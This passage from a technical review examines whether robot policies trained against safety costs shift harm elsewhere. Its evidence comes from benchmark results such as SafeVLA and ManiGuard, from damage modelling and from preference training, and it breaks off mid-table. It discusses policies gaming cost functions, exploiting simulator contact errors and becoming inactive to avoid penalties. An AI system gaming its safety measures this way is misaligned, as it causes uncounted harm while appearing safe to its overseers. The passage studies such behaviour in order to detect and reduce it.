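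This argument is much weaker for harm that doesn't affect the task. A robot that wipes a glass shelf with 25 newtons of force instead of the simulated 7.1 still cleans it, so the task transfers successfully even though the robot exceeds its force ceiling. Engineers may not notice the excess force until they measure it or the glass cracks.

In the physical test of *SafeVLA*, the robot avoided obstacles. This suggests that the policy could still recognise and steer around them in a real room, but avoiding contact doesn't test whether the simulator calculates contact forces correctly.

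Zhang and colleagues' cost function is probably less vulnerable to soft contact than a force ceiling would be. It counts collisions and disturbed objects, and a soft collision still counts as a collision. A contact that the simulator misses altogether would be a bigger problem, because the cost function would not count it.

Engineers could check whether training exploits a contact error by running the three-policy test described earlier and measuring forces on a physical robot, since a harm measure from the original simulator would share its errors. If real forces exceed simulated ones by the same amount for all three policies, the simulator is simply inaccurate. If the gap is larger for the policy trained with the cost, and that policy's real forces are no lower than those of the other two, training has probably exploited the error.

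## Does training against some harms increase others?

Training against a cost can increase other harms if avoiding one kind of harm makes another more likely. For example, a robot that swerves to miss a vase may spill the coffee it is carrying. Such cases are easy to imagine, but in the few experiments that measured several harms at once, most of the harms fell together, with one small exception.

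Harm can shift to another type of damage, to another victim, to a later time, or into things that the robot fails to do.

### Another type of damage, or another victim

Suppose a robot carries a level cup of radius R = 3.5 cm, with the coffee 1 cm below the rim. While the cup accelerates sideways at a steady rate a, the surface of the coffee tilts and rises at one side by

rise = R × a / g

The coffee spills once the acceleration exceeds 2.8 metres per second squared. On a straight path at constant speed the robot spills nothing, but its arm hits the vase. If it goes around the vase at 1 metre per second on a curve with a radius of 30 cm, the acceleration is 3.3 metres per second squared and the coffee spills. Halving the speed would prevent the spill, but the robot would take longer and earn less reward, so a collision cost favours the fast curve.

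The 15° tilt rule that Fan and colleagues use for held objects would miss this accident, because the cup itself stays level.

Costs on the robot's movement can conflict in a similar way. If a cost measures only the change from one motor command to the next, a robot that pushes steadily at full strength has a cost of zero. Engineers can add a penalty on the size of the commands, but grasping and lifting often need quick, firm corrections, so the two penalties together may stop the robot from doing its task. If success collapses while one of the penalised quantities rises, it is more likely that training failed than that the robot learned to game the penalties.

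The new victim may be the robot itself. Suppose it has to move a 3 kg cast-iron pan, and the cost covers only damage to furniture. Sliding the pan scratches the counter but puts little load on the wrist. Lifting it spares the counter, but if the pan's centre of mass is 45 cm from a wrist joint, that joint may have to hold

3 × 9.81 × 0.45 ≈ 13.2 newton-metres

That is more than the 12 newton-metre rating of the wrist joints in Fan and colleagues' tests, but far below the limit in their torque rule.

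### Harm after the episode ends

A cost function includes only events that occur before the episode ends. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, an episode lasts at most 600 steps, and the robot can end it sooner because terminating is one of its 20 actions. If a bottle is still rocking when the episode ends and then falls, the fall adds nothing to the total cost. Nobody has reported a policy that learned to end episodes early to avoid such costs.

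Some harm takes much longer to occur. Suppose the robot puts down an 80 g knife, 20 cm long, with 9 cm hanging over the edge of a table. The knife's balance point is at its middle, 1 cm inside the edge, so it lies still and the episode ends with a cost of zero. Later, a downward touch of about 0.09 newtons on the overhanging end is enough to tip the knife off the table.

Zhang and colleagues' nudge test for unstable objects might classify the knife as unstable if the test runs after the robot has put the knife down. But the test pushes in a random direction. A sideways push of 0.2 newtons through the middle of the knife would not overcome friction, which is about 0.31 newtons for a coefficient of 0.4, so the knife would count as stable.

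*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds a reward for what the agent could still achieve from the final state of an episode. It estimates this by simulating hypothetical later tasks. Breaking a bottle would reduce the reward, because no later task could use the bottle. Leaving a knife out might not reduce it, because a simulated robot could still pick the knife up safely.

Delay can also reduce a penalty's weight within an episode. Zhang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the robot leaves a box in a doorway and runs into it 100 steps later, the collision counts against the decision to leave it there only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as much as an immediate collision would. After 300 steps, it counts about 5% as much.

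### Harm by not acting

A robot that stands still rarely hits anything, so most physical cost functions assign it a cost of zero. Suppose the task is to take a smoking pan off the hob, and the robot has a 2% chance of breaking a glass on the way. If the limit is 0.01 broken glasses per episode, the robot can meet it by acting in only half of its episodes. In the other half, it leaves the pan to burn, which the cost function does not count.

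Task reward discourages this kind of neglect, because the robot loses reward for every pan it leaves. The neglect also lowers the success rate, so engineers are likely to notice it. The danger is greater when the harm is unrelated to the task. If the robot is fetching a cup when the pan starts to smoke, it gets no reward for helping and risks a cost if it tries.

Strict cost limits can produce policies that do very little. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* notes that in driving simulations, a cost added up over each episode can favour policies that make little progress. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the cost limit to zero and compared their training method with ten others on simulated tasks. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without exceeding a speed limit. The C-TRPO method produced a policy that never broke the speed limit but earned an average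 reward of only 4.2. The policy from *SB-TRPO* also never broke it and earned 860, so the speed limit did not require such caution.

On a harder task, in which a simple robot had to reach goals among hazards, the policies showed a trade-off between earning reward and avoiding violations. The C-TRPO policy completed 88% of its episodes without a violation, but its average reward was −2.5. The SB-TRPO policy had a higher average reward, 2.4, but completed only 68% of its episodes without a violation.

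The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained did not become generally inactive. It succeeded slightly more often than FLaRe, the policy trained on task reward alone, in all three of their tasks:

| Task | Task reward alone | Task reward with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5% | 63.7% |

In a set of nearly impossible tasks, the policy usually explored cautiously for a while and then mostly stopped moving. Its average cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. Giving up is sensible when a cup is missing, but it would be harmful if the robot were looking for the source of a gas leak.

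Another test shows why cost needs to be read together with success. When Zhang and colleagues changed the order of the instructions, the policy's success rate on the object-finding task fell from 86.5% to 19.5%, but its cost also fell, from 1.854 to 1.285, so judging by cost alone would suggest that the policy had improved.

Some of the remaining cost may be avoidable without making the robot more passive. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that the usual penalty on expected total cost often either leaves violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method pursues reward where the robot is safe and focuses on recovery when the robot nears danger. Across five benchmarks, it cut cost by an average of 57% relative to *SafeVLA* and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

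### One limit for several harms

Harm can also shift between categories that the cost function does count. Suppose a robot has three routes through a room, and the cost function adds 1 for each knock against furniture and 1 for each broken glass.

| Route | Reward | Furniture knocks | Broken glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the chairs | 1.0 | 6 | 0 |
| Past the glass shelf | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| The long way round | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

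With no limit on cost, the robot always goes between the chairs. If the engineers limit the average total cost per episode to 2, the best policy goes between the chairs in 20% of episodes and past the shelf in 80%. The average cost falls from 6 to 2, but the robot now breaks an average of 0.8 glasses per episode, up from zero.

Separate limits would prevent this. Suppose the engineers allow an average of 1.8 knocks and 0.2 broken glasses, which still add up to 2. The best policy then takes the chair route in 30% of episodes, the shelf route in 20% and the long way in the other half. If a broken glass is ten times as bad as a knock, the three policies compare as follows:

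| Training | Reward | Knocks | Broken glasses | Harm, in knocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.00 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| One limit on the total | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Separate limits | 0.73 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

The single limit cut the measured cost by two thirds but raised harm by more than half. This counts as gaming because the cost function, although it records every breakage, scores a broken glass too low.

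The penalty weights explain the difference. With one limit, there is a single weight λ, which settles at 0.02 in this example, so a broken glass and a knock each cancel 0.02 units of reward. With separate limits, the combined score becomes

R(π) − λ₁ × (C₁(π) − b₁) − λ₂ × (C₂(π) − b₂)

where C₁ counts knocks and C₂ counts broken glasses. The weights settle at about 0.083 for a knock and 0.4 for a broken glass. Training finds these values from the limits, so the engineers don't have to say how many knocks equal one glass.

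If the engineers know the ratio, they can keep a single total and count each glass as 10. With the limit still at 2, the best policy never goes past the shelf, and harm falls to 2.0. But the ratio is often hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues gave every violation the same weight because severity depends on the setting. For example, broken glassware in a laboratory can be much worse than a dropped cup at home.

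In the paper's general formulation, each cost has its own limit and its own λ. But training used one λ for the combined cost, so the policy could in principle have made the same trade-off as the robot in the example.

### What separate limits change in practice

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tested separate limits with a simulated car that had to push an object to a goal. The car incurred one cost for entering hazard areas and another for touching pillars. The policy received both limits as inputs, so the same trained policy could run under different combinations:

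| Hazard limit | Pillar limit | Reward | Hazard cost | Pillar cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5.55 | 10.69 | 7.19 |
| 0 | 25 | 2.64 | 1.40 | 5.23 |
| 25 | 0 | 3.72 | 7.86 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.59 | 1.22 |

Avoiding hazards did not push the car into pillars. When the hazard limit dropped from 25 to 0, the pillar cost fell from 7.19 to 5.23, even though the pillar limit left plenty of room for it to rise. Tightening the pillar limit also lowered the hazard cost. Rewards fell too, which suggests that the car did less of the task and so had fewer chances to do either kind of damage.

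These results are some of the best evidence that training against some harms does not automatically increase others. However, they come from a car whose two harms were both measured, so they don't show whether a robot arm would cause more of a harm that isn't measured. The comparison also gave one policy different limits rather than retraining it under each. Costs stayed above zero even when the limits were zero, so giving a harm its own limit does not guarantee that the policy will stay within it.

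Policies sometimes use spare allowance. Wagner and colleagues raised the limit for the ten comparison methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the resulting policies became much less safe, in line with the new limit, but earned little more reward. A generous limit for one category could therefore permit harm that brings little benefit.

Adding limits can also make training harder. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies redundant and conflicting constraints as difficult cases. In one experiment, an existing method could not handle imbalanced constraints and learned an unsafe policy with a high reward. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tracks the remaining allowance for each cost separately and permits only actions that are safe for every cost. This prevents the robot from using up its allowance for broken glasses just because it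 has hit no furniture, but it may leave few actions to choose from.

Fan and colleagues avoided trade-offs between their rules by training π0.5 to prefer successful episodes that broke no rule over successful ones that broke at least one. Under this scheme, the policy gains nothing by overloading a joint to avoid displacing a bottle, because the episode still breaks a rule. The share of test episodes that broke no rule rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

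These methods can limit only the harms they have categories for. A robot with separate limits for knocks and broken glasses can still spill coffee by taking a curve too fast.

### Did other harms rise in the SafeVLA experiments?

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on household robots. On the five rules that they had not used in training, their policy averaged 0.530 violations per episode in total, compared with 11.140 for FLaRe and 9.647 for the starting policy. All five categories fell, including the two that the earlier comparison left out:

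| Average violations per episode | Starting policy | Task reward alone | Task reward with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper contact with electrical appliances | 0.436 | 0.351 | 0.015 |
| Stuck in or hitting a doorway | 1.667 | 1.548 | 0.065 |

The published total for FLaRe seems wrong, because its five categories add up to only 8.150. Using that sum instead, the policy trained with the cost still had about 93% fewer violations, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

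This is good evidence that training did not cause a general shift to other kinds of collision or disturbance. It is weaker evidence about harms the cost function misses, because the old and new rules overlap heavily. The new rules also don't cover strain on the robot's joints or harm that occurs after the episode ends.

The results for the five original costs contain one possible shift:

| Average cost per episode | Starting policy | Task reward alone | Task reward with the cost |
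|---|---|---|---|
| Tight corners | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spots | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collections | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical points | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Total | 13.279 | 12.010 | 1.770 |

The policy trained with the cost function had an 85% lower total cost than FLaRe, the reward-only control, but its cost for dangerous equipment was more than three times as high. That cost was still 70% lower than the starting policy's, so a before-and-after comparison would have missed the possible shift toward this harm.

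The averages represent few violations. The object-finding test has 200 episodes, and every figure for the two further-trained policies is a multiple of 1/200, so the table probably comes from a test of that size. If so, the dangerous-equipment costs correspond to 4 violations for FLaRe and 13 for the policy trained with the cost.

If those 17 violations were independent and equally likely under either policy, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. But they probably weren't independent, because violations are counted at every step. A robot that pushed against a grill for ten steps could account for most of the 13. Dangerous equipment also stands out only because it was the one category of five to rise, and chance is more likely to produce a split this uneven in any of five categories than in one chosen beforehand.

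The increase in dangerous-equipment cost, 0.045, is smaller than the variation between repeated tests. In different tables, Zhang and colleagues report average total costs of 1.770, 1.854 and 1.920 for their policy on the original rules, a range of 0.15. Repeating the test with several training runs and counting separate incidents instead of steps would show whether the increase is real.

Even if the increase in dangerous-equipment violations is real, an average one would have to be about 229 times as bad as an average violation of the other kinds for overall harm to rise, because costs in the other four categories fell by a total of 10.285 per episode. That is implausible if the robot brushed against a cold grill, but less so if it brushed against a gas canister, and the cost function gives both the same score.

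## How can such policies be found, and how often do current ones fail?

To find a policy that satisfies its cost function while causing harm, engineers have to measure the harm separately. They can do most of this in simulation with episodes they have already recorded, and then check the results on a physical robot.

### A procedure for finding uncounted harm

To find such policies, engineers should settle on a held-out harm measure before training. It should describe outcomes, such as which objects ended up toppled, broken, spilled or on the floor, including objects unrelated to the task. In the fetching scene, a check for bottles lying on their side would detect the accident whether the robot's hand, its forearm or a dragged tray caused it. An outcome measure can therefore reveal harm that arises in ways nobody predicted. But it misses damage that the simulator doesn't model, such as a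 scratch, and it is no longer held out once the engineers use it to train or choose policies.

The engineers then apply this measure to the episodes that the training cost scores as clean. If 900 of 1,000 test episodes have zero cost and the robot topples something in 45 of those, the cost function misses harm in 5% of the zero-cost episodes. Re-scoring takes little computing time. Fan and colleagues applied their existing rules and a new one to 600 recorded episodes in 1.3 seconds on a single processor core. But re-scoring works only if the recordings contain the signals that the measure needs. If the engineers find no harm in n episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 episodes that is 1.5%, or about two accidents a week for a robot that fetches 20 things a day.

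Re-scoring shows that harm occurred, but not whether training against the cost caused it. To find out whether it did, the engineers have to re-score all three policies in the test for gaming described earlier.

Re-scoring is also affected by any errors in the simulated physics, so the next step is to rerun the policy with stiffer contacts, a shorter time step, and higher and lower friction. In the earlier example, the robot pressing on a glass shelf stayed below its 20-newton limit with soft contacts and exceeded it with stiff ones. That change shows the low cost depended on the contact setting. The test doesn't show which setting is closer to reality, and it can't expose a fault that all the settings share, such as a wine-glass stem missing from the collision shape. The comparison of sliding and blocking in VLN-SAFE is a published test of this kind.

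Engineers first need several runs at the original settings, because results can change even when the settings stay the same. Rasouli and colleagues reran RLC, the policy that won a 2025 contest in simulated household tasks, using its published network and random seeds. On three tasks, their scores differed from the posted ones by more than 27%. They suspect that small random changes in how the simulator draws light, shadows and objects caused the differences.

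Next, reviewers should watch videos of episodes with low cost and high reward, since a policy that games its cost would produce that combination. Video can reveal harm that no rule describes. The experts who reviewed RLC's recordings for Rasouli and colleagues sorted its errors into ten categories, including some that a force sensor would never detect, such as putting a shoe in the fridge. They also noticed that the robot's collisions almost always involved things it wasn't handling, such as the table it was about to put plates on. But video doesn't show how hard the robot pressed or what happened outside the frame. Episodes picked because they look suspicious also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, which requires a random sample.

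Finally, the engineers repeat the test on a physical robot, which is the only way to find out whether real objects break. Measurement is harder there. Of the nine signals that Fan and colleagues' rules need, a standard robot arm supplies three directly, five need calibration, and one, the movement of bystander objects, needs extra sensors. Physical trials are also slow, so they are poorly suited to finding rare accidents.

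### How often current policies break safety rules

Most of the tested policies were trained without a safety cost, so their failure rates show how much harm success scores miss, but not how often policies satisfy a safety cost while still causing harm.

Fan and colleagues ran the broadest survey, testing 18 policies on the tabletop tasks in LIBERO and nine on the kitchen tasks in RoboCasa-365, with 24 different policies in all. They checked 22,500 episodes against the eight families of rules described earlier: three limits on contact force, and one rule each for displaced bystander objects, tilting, slipping, joint torque and collisions between parts of the arm. No policy broke the torque or slipping rule in any episode, so all the violations involved the other six families.

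Fifteen of the tabletop policies had success rates above 90%, and they broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of all their episodes. In the kitchen tasks, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the kitchen figures exclude failed episodes.

A third figure, the success-but-unsafe rate, is the share of all episodes in which the robot completes the task and also breaks a rule. The table shows how the measures differ for five of the policies:

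| Policy | Tasks | Success rate | Episodes that break no rule | Success-but-unsafe rate | Share of successes that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 17% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Tabletop | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 16% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 46% |

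OpenVLA-7B has the lowest success-but-unsafe rate of all 18 tabletop policies, partly because it often fails. It still breaks a rule in more than a fifth of its episodes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 but breaks a rule in the same share of its successes, so its success-but-unsafe rate is also almost twice as high.

Failed attempts are more dangerous than successful ones. Across 18,000 of the episodes, 58% of failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of successes. A more competent policy therefore avoids some harm by failing less often. But when Fan and colleagues compared the policies within each of five task sets, the most successful policy was also the safest in only two.

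Two of the tabletop policies were trained with reinforcement learning, though not to follow these rules. They broke a rule in 21.8% and 23.6% of episodes, within the range for policies trained only by imitation.

How often a policy breaks rules also differs from how badly it breaks them. The severity score from Fan and colleagues, which counts only the worst moment of an episode, compares each violation with a severe level, usually twice the limit:

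severity = (measured value − limit) / (severe level − limit)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 250 newtons scores 0.25 and one of 500 newtons scores 1.

In the kitchen tasks, π0 had the lowest success-but-unsafe rate of the nine policies, at 12.3%, but the highest average severity, at 0.318. Its successor π0.5 had a rate of 19.8% and an average severity of 0.195. π0's many failures explain only part of the severity gap. Its violations were also worse, with an average severity of about 0.57 among episodes that broke a rule, compared with about 0.40 for π0.5.

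### When every policy fails the same task

In a kitchen task that involves moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a rule in every successful episode. This could mean that the task can't be done without the forbidden contact, or that the rule forbids something harmless. It could also mean that all the policies learned the same avoidable behavior, perhaps from similar demonstrations.

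Fan and colleagues looked for more cases by finding the policy whose successes broke rules least often on each of the 58 tasks where at least three policies succeeded. Even the safest policy had some unsafe successes in 26 of the tasks, and in four of those, more than half of its successes were unsafe. The four include the drawer task, moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, and turning on a microwave. The researchers caution that these figures don't prove the violations were unavoidable.

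A single safe success would prove that the violations were avoidable. If a person controlling the arm remotely can empty the drawer without breaking a rule, the policies are at fault. If nobody can, engineers should check whether the contact does damage. If it is harmless, such as a firm push on a drawer built to take it, the rule needs an exemption or a higher threshold. If it does damage, the task needs a different gripper or layout.

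Some benchmarks include proof that their tasks can be done safely. For *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 200 household manipulation tasks and released 40 demonstrations of each, generated by a motion planner with the option of a human operator. They kept a demonstration only if it completed the task without breaking a safety rule, so when a policy behaves unsafely on one of these tasks, we know a safe solution was possible.

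### Policies that look safe because they do nothing

A robot can easily avoid breaking rules by standing still, so Fan and colleagues counted the episodes in which the robot never touched anything. Of the 81 combinations of policy and task set, 70 had no such episodes, and in the other 11 they made up at most 7.2% of episodes. Excluding them changed the safety rates by no more than 3.8 percentage points, so inactivity explains very little of the results.

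It explains much more in the tests by Peng and colleagues. They first ran three VLAs without extra training on the test tasks. The policies broke no rule in 77.7% to 83.3% of episodes, which looks better than many of the tabletop results above, but they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. Half to four fifths of this apparent safety came from episodes in which the robot never touched an object relevant to the task.

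To separate caution from inactivity, Peng and colleagues call an episode engaged once any part of the arm touches a relevant object, and use the identity

violation rate = share of episodes engaged × violation rate among engaged episodes

Before extra training, π0.5 engaged in 41% of episodes and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all episodes. After training on the safe demonstrations, it engaged in 84% and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of all episodes. The policy became much safer when it engaged, even though the overall rate fell only slightly.

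For another policy, SmolVLA, the overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3% after the same kind of training because the policy acted more often, even though its rate among engaged episodes fell. An engineer looking only at the overall rate would conclude that training on safe demonstrations had made SmolVLA more dangerous.

This training used no cost function, so its results don't show whether policies would game one. The same rules filtered the demonstrations and scored the tests, so the improvement was not checked against a held-out measure of harm.

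### How much the rates depend on the thresholds

The earlier comparison of force ceilings showed that the rates depend strongly on a single threshold. Fan and colleagues also loosened the limits on force, displacement, tilt and torque together, to a very generous 500 newtons, 50 mm, 30° and 176 newton-metres. Under these limits, 2.4% of tabletop successes still broke a rule, compared with 19.0% of kitchen successes. Most of the tabletop violations under the stricter limits were therefore moderate.

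Many episodes were still unsafe when brief force spikes were excluded. When force violations counted only if they lasted at least two control steps, the fifteen most successful tabletop policies broke a rule in 10% to 22% of episodes, and 26% to 46% of kitchen successes were unsafe.

Fan and colleagues describe the ranking of policies as largely stable under moderate changes to the thresholds. They tried six changes on five task sets with three safety measures, which makes 90 comparisons, and the top policy stayed the same in 72. But in 33 comparisons, the new threshold didn't change any policy's score, so the ranking could not have changed. The top policy stayed the same in 39 of the other 57, or about two thirds. Raising the force ceiling to 500 newtons replaced the safest policy, or left it tied with another, in all five task sets. Someone choosing a robot policy by its safety rank should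 therefore check the rank at a threshold that suits the objects the robot will handle.

None of these tests changed the simulated physics, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded force peaks partly reflect the software.

### Unsafe successes on a physical arm

The small physical test with SmolVLA shows that unsafe successes also happen outside simulation. The arm put the right grocery item in the box in 26 of 40 attempts, and four of those successes broke a rule. In all four, the item slipped or fell before the intended release but still landed in the box. In one, the robot also moved another object.

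Four out of 26 is 15%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 34%. The test also checked only two of the eight rule families, so it could have missed a hard press against the table.

### Scoring the outcome instead of the contact

The measures proposed by Rasouli and colleagues come closer to the outcome-based harm measure that the procedure calls for. They start from the standard score in BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household tasks, which is the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot has met by the end. Their safety score is

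(1/N) × Σ gᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

where N is the number of sub-goals. For each sub-goal i, g is 1 if the robot met it, p is 1 if the object is upright enough, and h is 1 if the robot didn't drop or mishandle the object. In one example, a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It leaves the door open and drops the mixer on the way, so its standard score is 3/4 and its safety score is 2/4.

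An extended version adds a sub-goal for each support object, such as a table or chopping board. The robot loses that credit if it knocks the object down, creates another hazard with it, or moves it by more than 10 cm. Rasouli and colleagues applied both versions to RLC and to Comet, the runner-up in the same contest, on 20 tasks:

| Average score | RLC | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 0.256 | 0.192 |
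| Safety score | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| Extended score | 0.356 | 0.304 |
| Extended score if no support object were disturbed | 0.395 | 0.338 |

The robots often mishandled objects, even though their safety scores were only slightly lower than their standard scores. The formula multiplies safety by success, so dropping a plate doesn't lower the safety score if the robot also fails to put the plate away. When RLC had to clear away plates and food, it averaged 1.6 violations involving target objects, but its score was 0.043 under both measures. RLC mishandled a target object at least once in 17 of the 20 tasks, and Comet did so in 16.

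The extended score has the opposite weakness, because it includes points for objects that the robot merely left alone. RLC scored 0.389 on cooking cabbage without meeting any of the sub-goals. The gap between the last two rows of the table, about 0.04 for RLC and 0.03 for Comet, is the useful number because it isolates the damage to support objects.

The plain violation counts are better than either score for finding uncounted harm, because they include harm in failed attempts and give no credit for inaction. RLC averaged 0.53 violations involving target objects and 0.35 involving support objects, while Comet averaged 0.59 and 0.31. Both policies often got stuck early, which gave them fewer chances to break anything, so a more capable policy with the same tendencies could do more damage.

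### Harm without a collision

Some harm depends on the order of events. If a robot's gripper touches raw chicken and then a clean bowl without being cleaned in between, it contaminates the bowl, even though both contacts may be gentle and necessary and neither is a collision.

In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for this kind of harm in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "after A, never B until C". Software tracks which rules are active at each step of an episode. Only one of the eight categories of rules covers collisions and other unsafe contact. The others include unstable grasps, objects that roll or fall after the robot lets go, liquid that misses the cup, and reaching into a half-open drawer.

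Violations are counted per opportunity, so that an active robot doesn't look worse just for doing more. Suppose one robot releases ten objects and two roll away, while another releases two and one rolls away. The first robot has more violations, but its rate is 0.2 per release, compared with 0.5 for the second.

Seven policies attempted 50 kitchen tasks and 40 tabletop tasks between them. Collisions and other bad contacts were the most common violations. In the kitchen, however, the risk per opportunity was about as high for two kinds of violation that a collision count would miss, those from releasing objects and those from starting an action too early, such as putting a pan on an occupied burner.

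The rate also rose with task length, from about 0.03 violations per opportunity in the simplest kitchen tasks to about 0.075 in the longest. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, the rate was about 0.10 for successful episodes and 0.06 for all episodes, so discarding failed episodes would have made those tasks look more dangerous.

Huang and colleagues also report that the most capable policies are often the least safe per opportunity, but the evidence for this is thin. On the tabletop tasks, more successful policies were safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. In the kitchen the correlation was +0.66, but it came from only five policies and was not statistically significant. The flat safety rates that Fan and colleagues found in the kitchen fit a weaker conclusion, that success there is a poor predictor of safety.

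The rules in the tests by Peng and colleagues cover spilling, toppling and dropping. They also require the robot to put the lid on a container before carrying it and to close a jar before lifting it. A robot that carries an open jar across the room without touching anything would pass a collision check but break the jar rule. After training on the safe demonstrations, the four policies completed between 7.5% and 29.8% of episodes safely. Between 6% and 21% of their successes broke a rule, as did 21% to 42% of the episodes in which they engaged. In two of the six families of tasks, every policy completed fewer than 2% of episodes safely.

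According to Fan and colleagues, ForesightSafety-VLA, another 2026 benchmark, adds up a safety cost over each episode and sorts episodes by both success and safety. The total can distinguish a robot that scrapes along a shelf for ten seconds from one that taps it once, which a record of whether a collision occurred can't do.

All these rules are easier to check in simulation, where software can read the exact position of every object. Huang and colleagues expect noisy sensors to make their rules less reliable on a physical robot, but have not yet measured by how much. Peng and colleagues scored their rules on a physical arm, and the results partly agreed with the simulation.

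## Which changes to the cost or the training reduce the harm?

When a robot causes harm that its cost function doesn't count, engineers can rewrite the cost function, change how training uses it, or change the scenes in which the robot learns. In published experiments, researchers have reported less harm with each of these changes. But each change leaves some kinds of harm untouched, and only a few of the experiments used a held-out harm measure to check the result.

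### Charging for damage instead of contact

As described earlier, the damage plug-in by Balaji and colleagues reduces an object's health from 100 when the load on it exceeds a threshold, at a rate set by Λ. An object can have several parts, and its health is that of its most damaged part. To calculate the load, the plug-in splits each contact force on a part into a component along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which mostly reflects impacts, and a component at right angles to it, which mostly reflects squeezing and pressing. The load is then

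load = α × force along the acceleration + β × force across it

where α and β set how sensitive the object is to each. Heat and liquid work in a similar way:

heat damage = Λ × (temperature − highest safe temperature)

liquid damage = Λ × (water particles touching the object − number it tolerates)

Both are zero within the safe range, and cold has a separate limit. For example, a laptop has a maximum safe temperature of 50 °C and a Λ for heat of 0.1, so at 60 °C it loses one point of health per simulation step. It can take 20 simulated water particles without damage and loses 5 points per step for each additional particle.

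A run counts as a safe completion if the robot finishes the task and every object's health stays above 95. The run therefore fails if even one water particle too many lands on the laptop.

This measure deals well with the toppled bottle, because the landing reduces its health even though the forearm's gentle push does not.

In three reinforcement learning experiments, Balaji and colleagues subtracted the damage from the task reward, using a fixed weight and no cost limit:

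| Task | Comparison policy | Safe completions, comparison | Safe completions, trained with damage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf | Imitation only | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | Imitation only | 20% | 100% |
| Put down a plate | Task reward only | almost 0% | over 80% |

Only the plate experiment includes a policy trained on the task reward alone, which is the control needed to test for gaming. That reward rose as the plate got closer to its target, so the policy dropped the plate. Adding the damage penalty produced a gentler placement. Each of the three experiments used the same health measure to compute the penalty and to score the result, so none of them can show whether the policies caused damage that the plug-in doesn't model.

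A test on a physical arm comes closer to a held-out check. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations recorded without any damage display, and another on a larger set from which they had removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy then made 20 attempts at shelving a box or pouring water. Unsafe behaviour meant visible outcomes, such as a toppled fragile object or water on a laptop. It occurred in 75% of attempts with the unfiltered policy and 15% with the filtered one, while task completion was 70% and 75% respectively. The simulated health score evidently tracks some real-world harm. But filtering demonstrations does not reward a policy for exploiting gaps in the score, so this result provides little evidence about gaming.

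The main weakness is that people set the damage parameters by hand. In the published table, a wine glass has a threshold of 15 newtons and a Λ of 100, so it takes no damage at 15 newtons but is destroyed in one step at 16. A coffee cup withstands 150 newtons. If someone gave the wine glass the coffee cup's settings, the cost function would not penalize a policy for hitting the glass with 100 newtons. The table has no row for an egg, although one of the tasks is to pick one up. With the default values, an egg would withstand 30 newtons, twice as much as the wine glass.

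Balaji and colleagues consider the parameters part of the environment that each user specifies, and suggest that language models could supply many of them. They also describe the damage formulas as approximations.

The formulas have two other gaps. They add mechanical damage at each simulation step without scaling it by the step's length, so halving the time step without changing Λ doubles the computed damage from the same steady squeeze. The load comes from the simulator's contact forces, so soft contact can also make the computed damage too low.

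### Preferring safe successes to unsafe ones

Preference training avoids putting a number on each harm. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Fan and colleagues used tabletop tasks in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate. They trained π0.5 to prefer the safer of two runs that both completed the task.

The policy ran eight times from each of 200 starting layouts. Of the 1,600 runs, 1,577 succeeded, and 202 of those successes broke a safety rule, almost always the one on displacement. Pairing safe and unsafe successes from the same layout gave 607 pairs. Both runs in a pair completed the task, so any preference between them has to come from the safety label.

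Training uses the policy's error in reproducing the recorded actions of a run. Let D⁺ be the change in that error for the safe run since training began, and D⁻ the change for the unsafe run. The quantity to minimise is

log(1 + exp(β × (D⁺ − D⁻))) + c × error on the safe run

with β set to 200 and c to 20. The first part falls as the policy gets better at reproducing the safe run relative to the unsafe one. The last term keeps it from losing the ability to reproduce the safe run along the way.

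Fan and colleagues tested every version on the same 200 episodes, with layouts that did not appear in training:

| Further training | Success rate | Episodes that break no rule |
|---|---|---|
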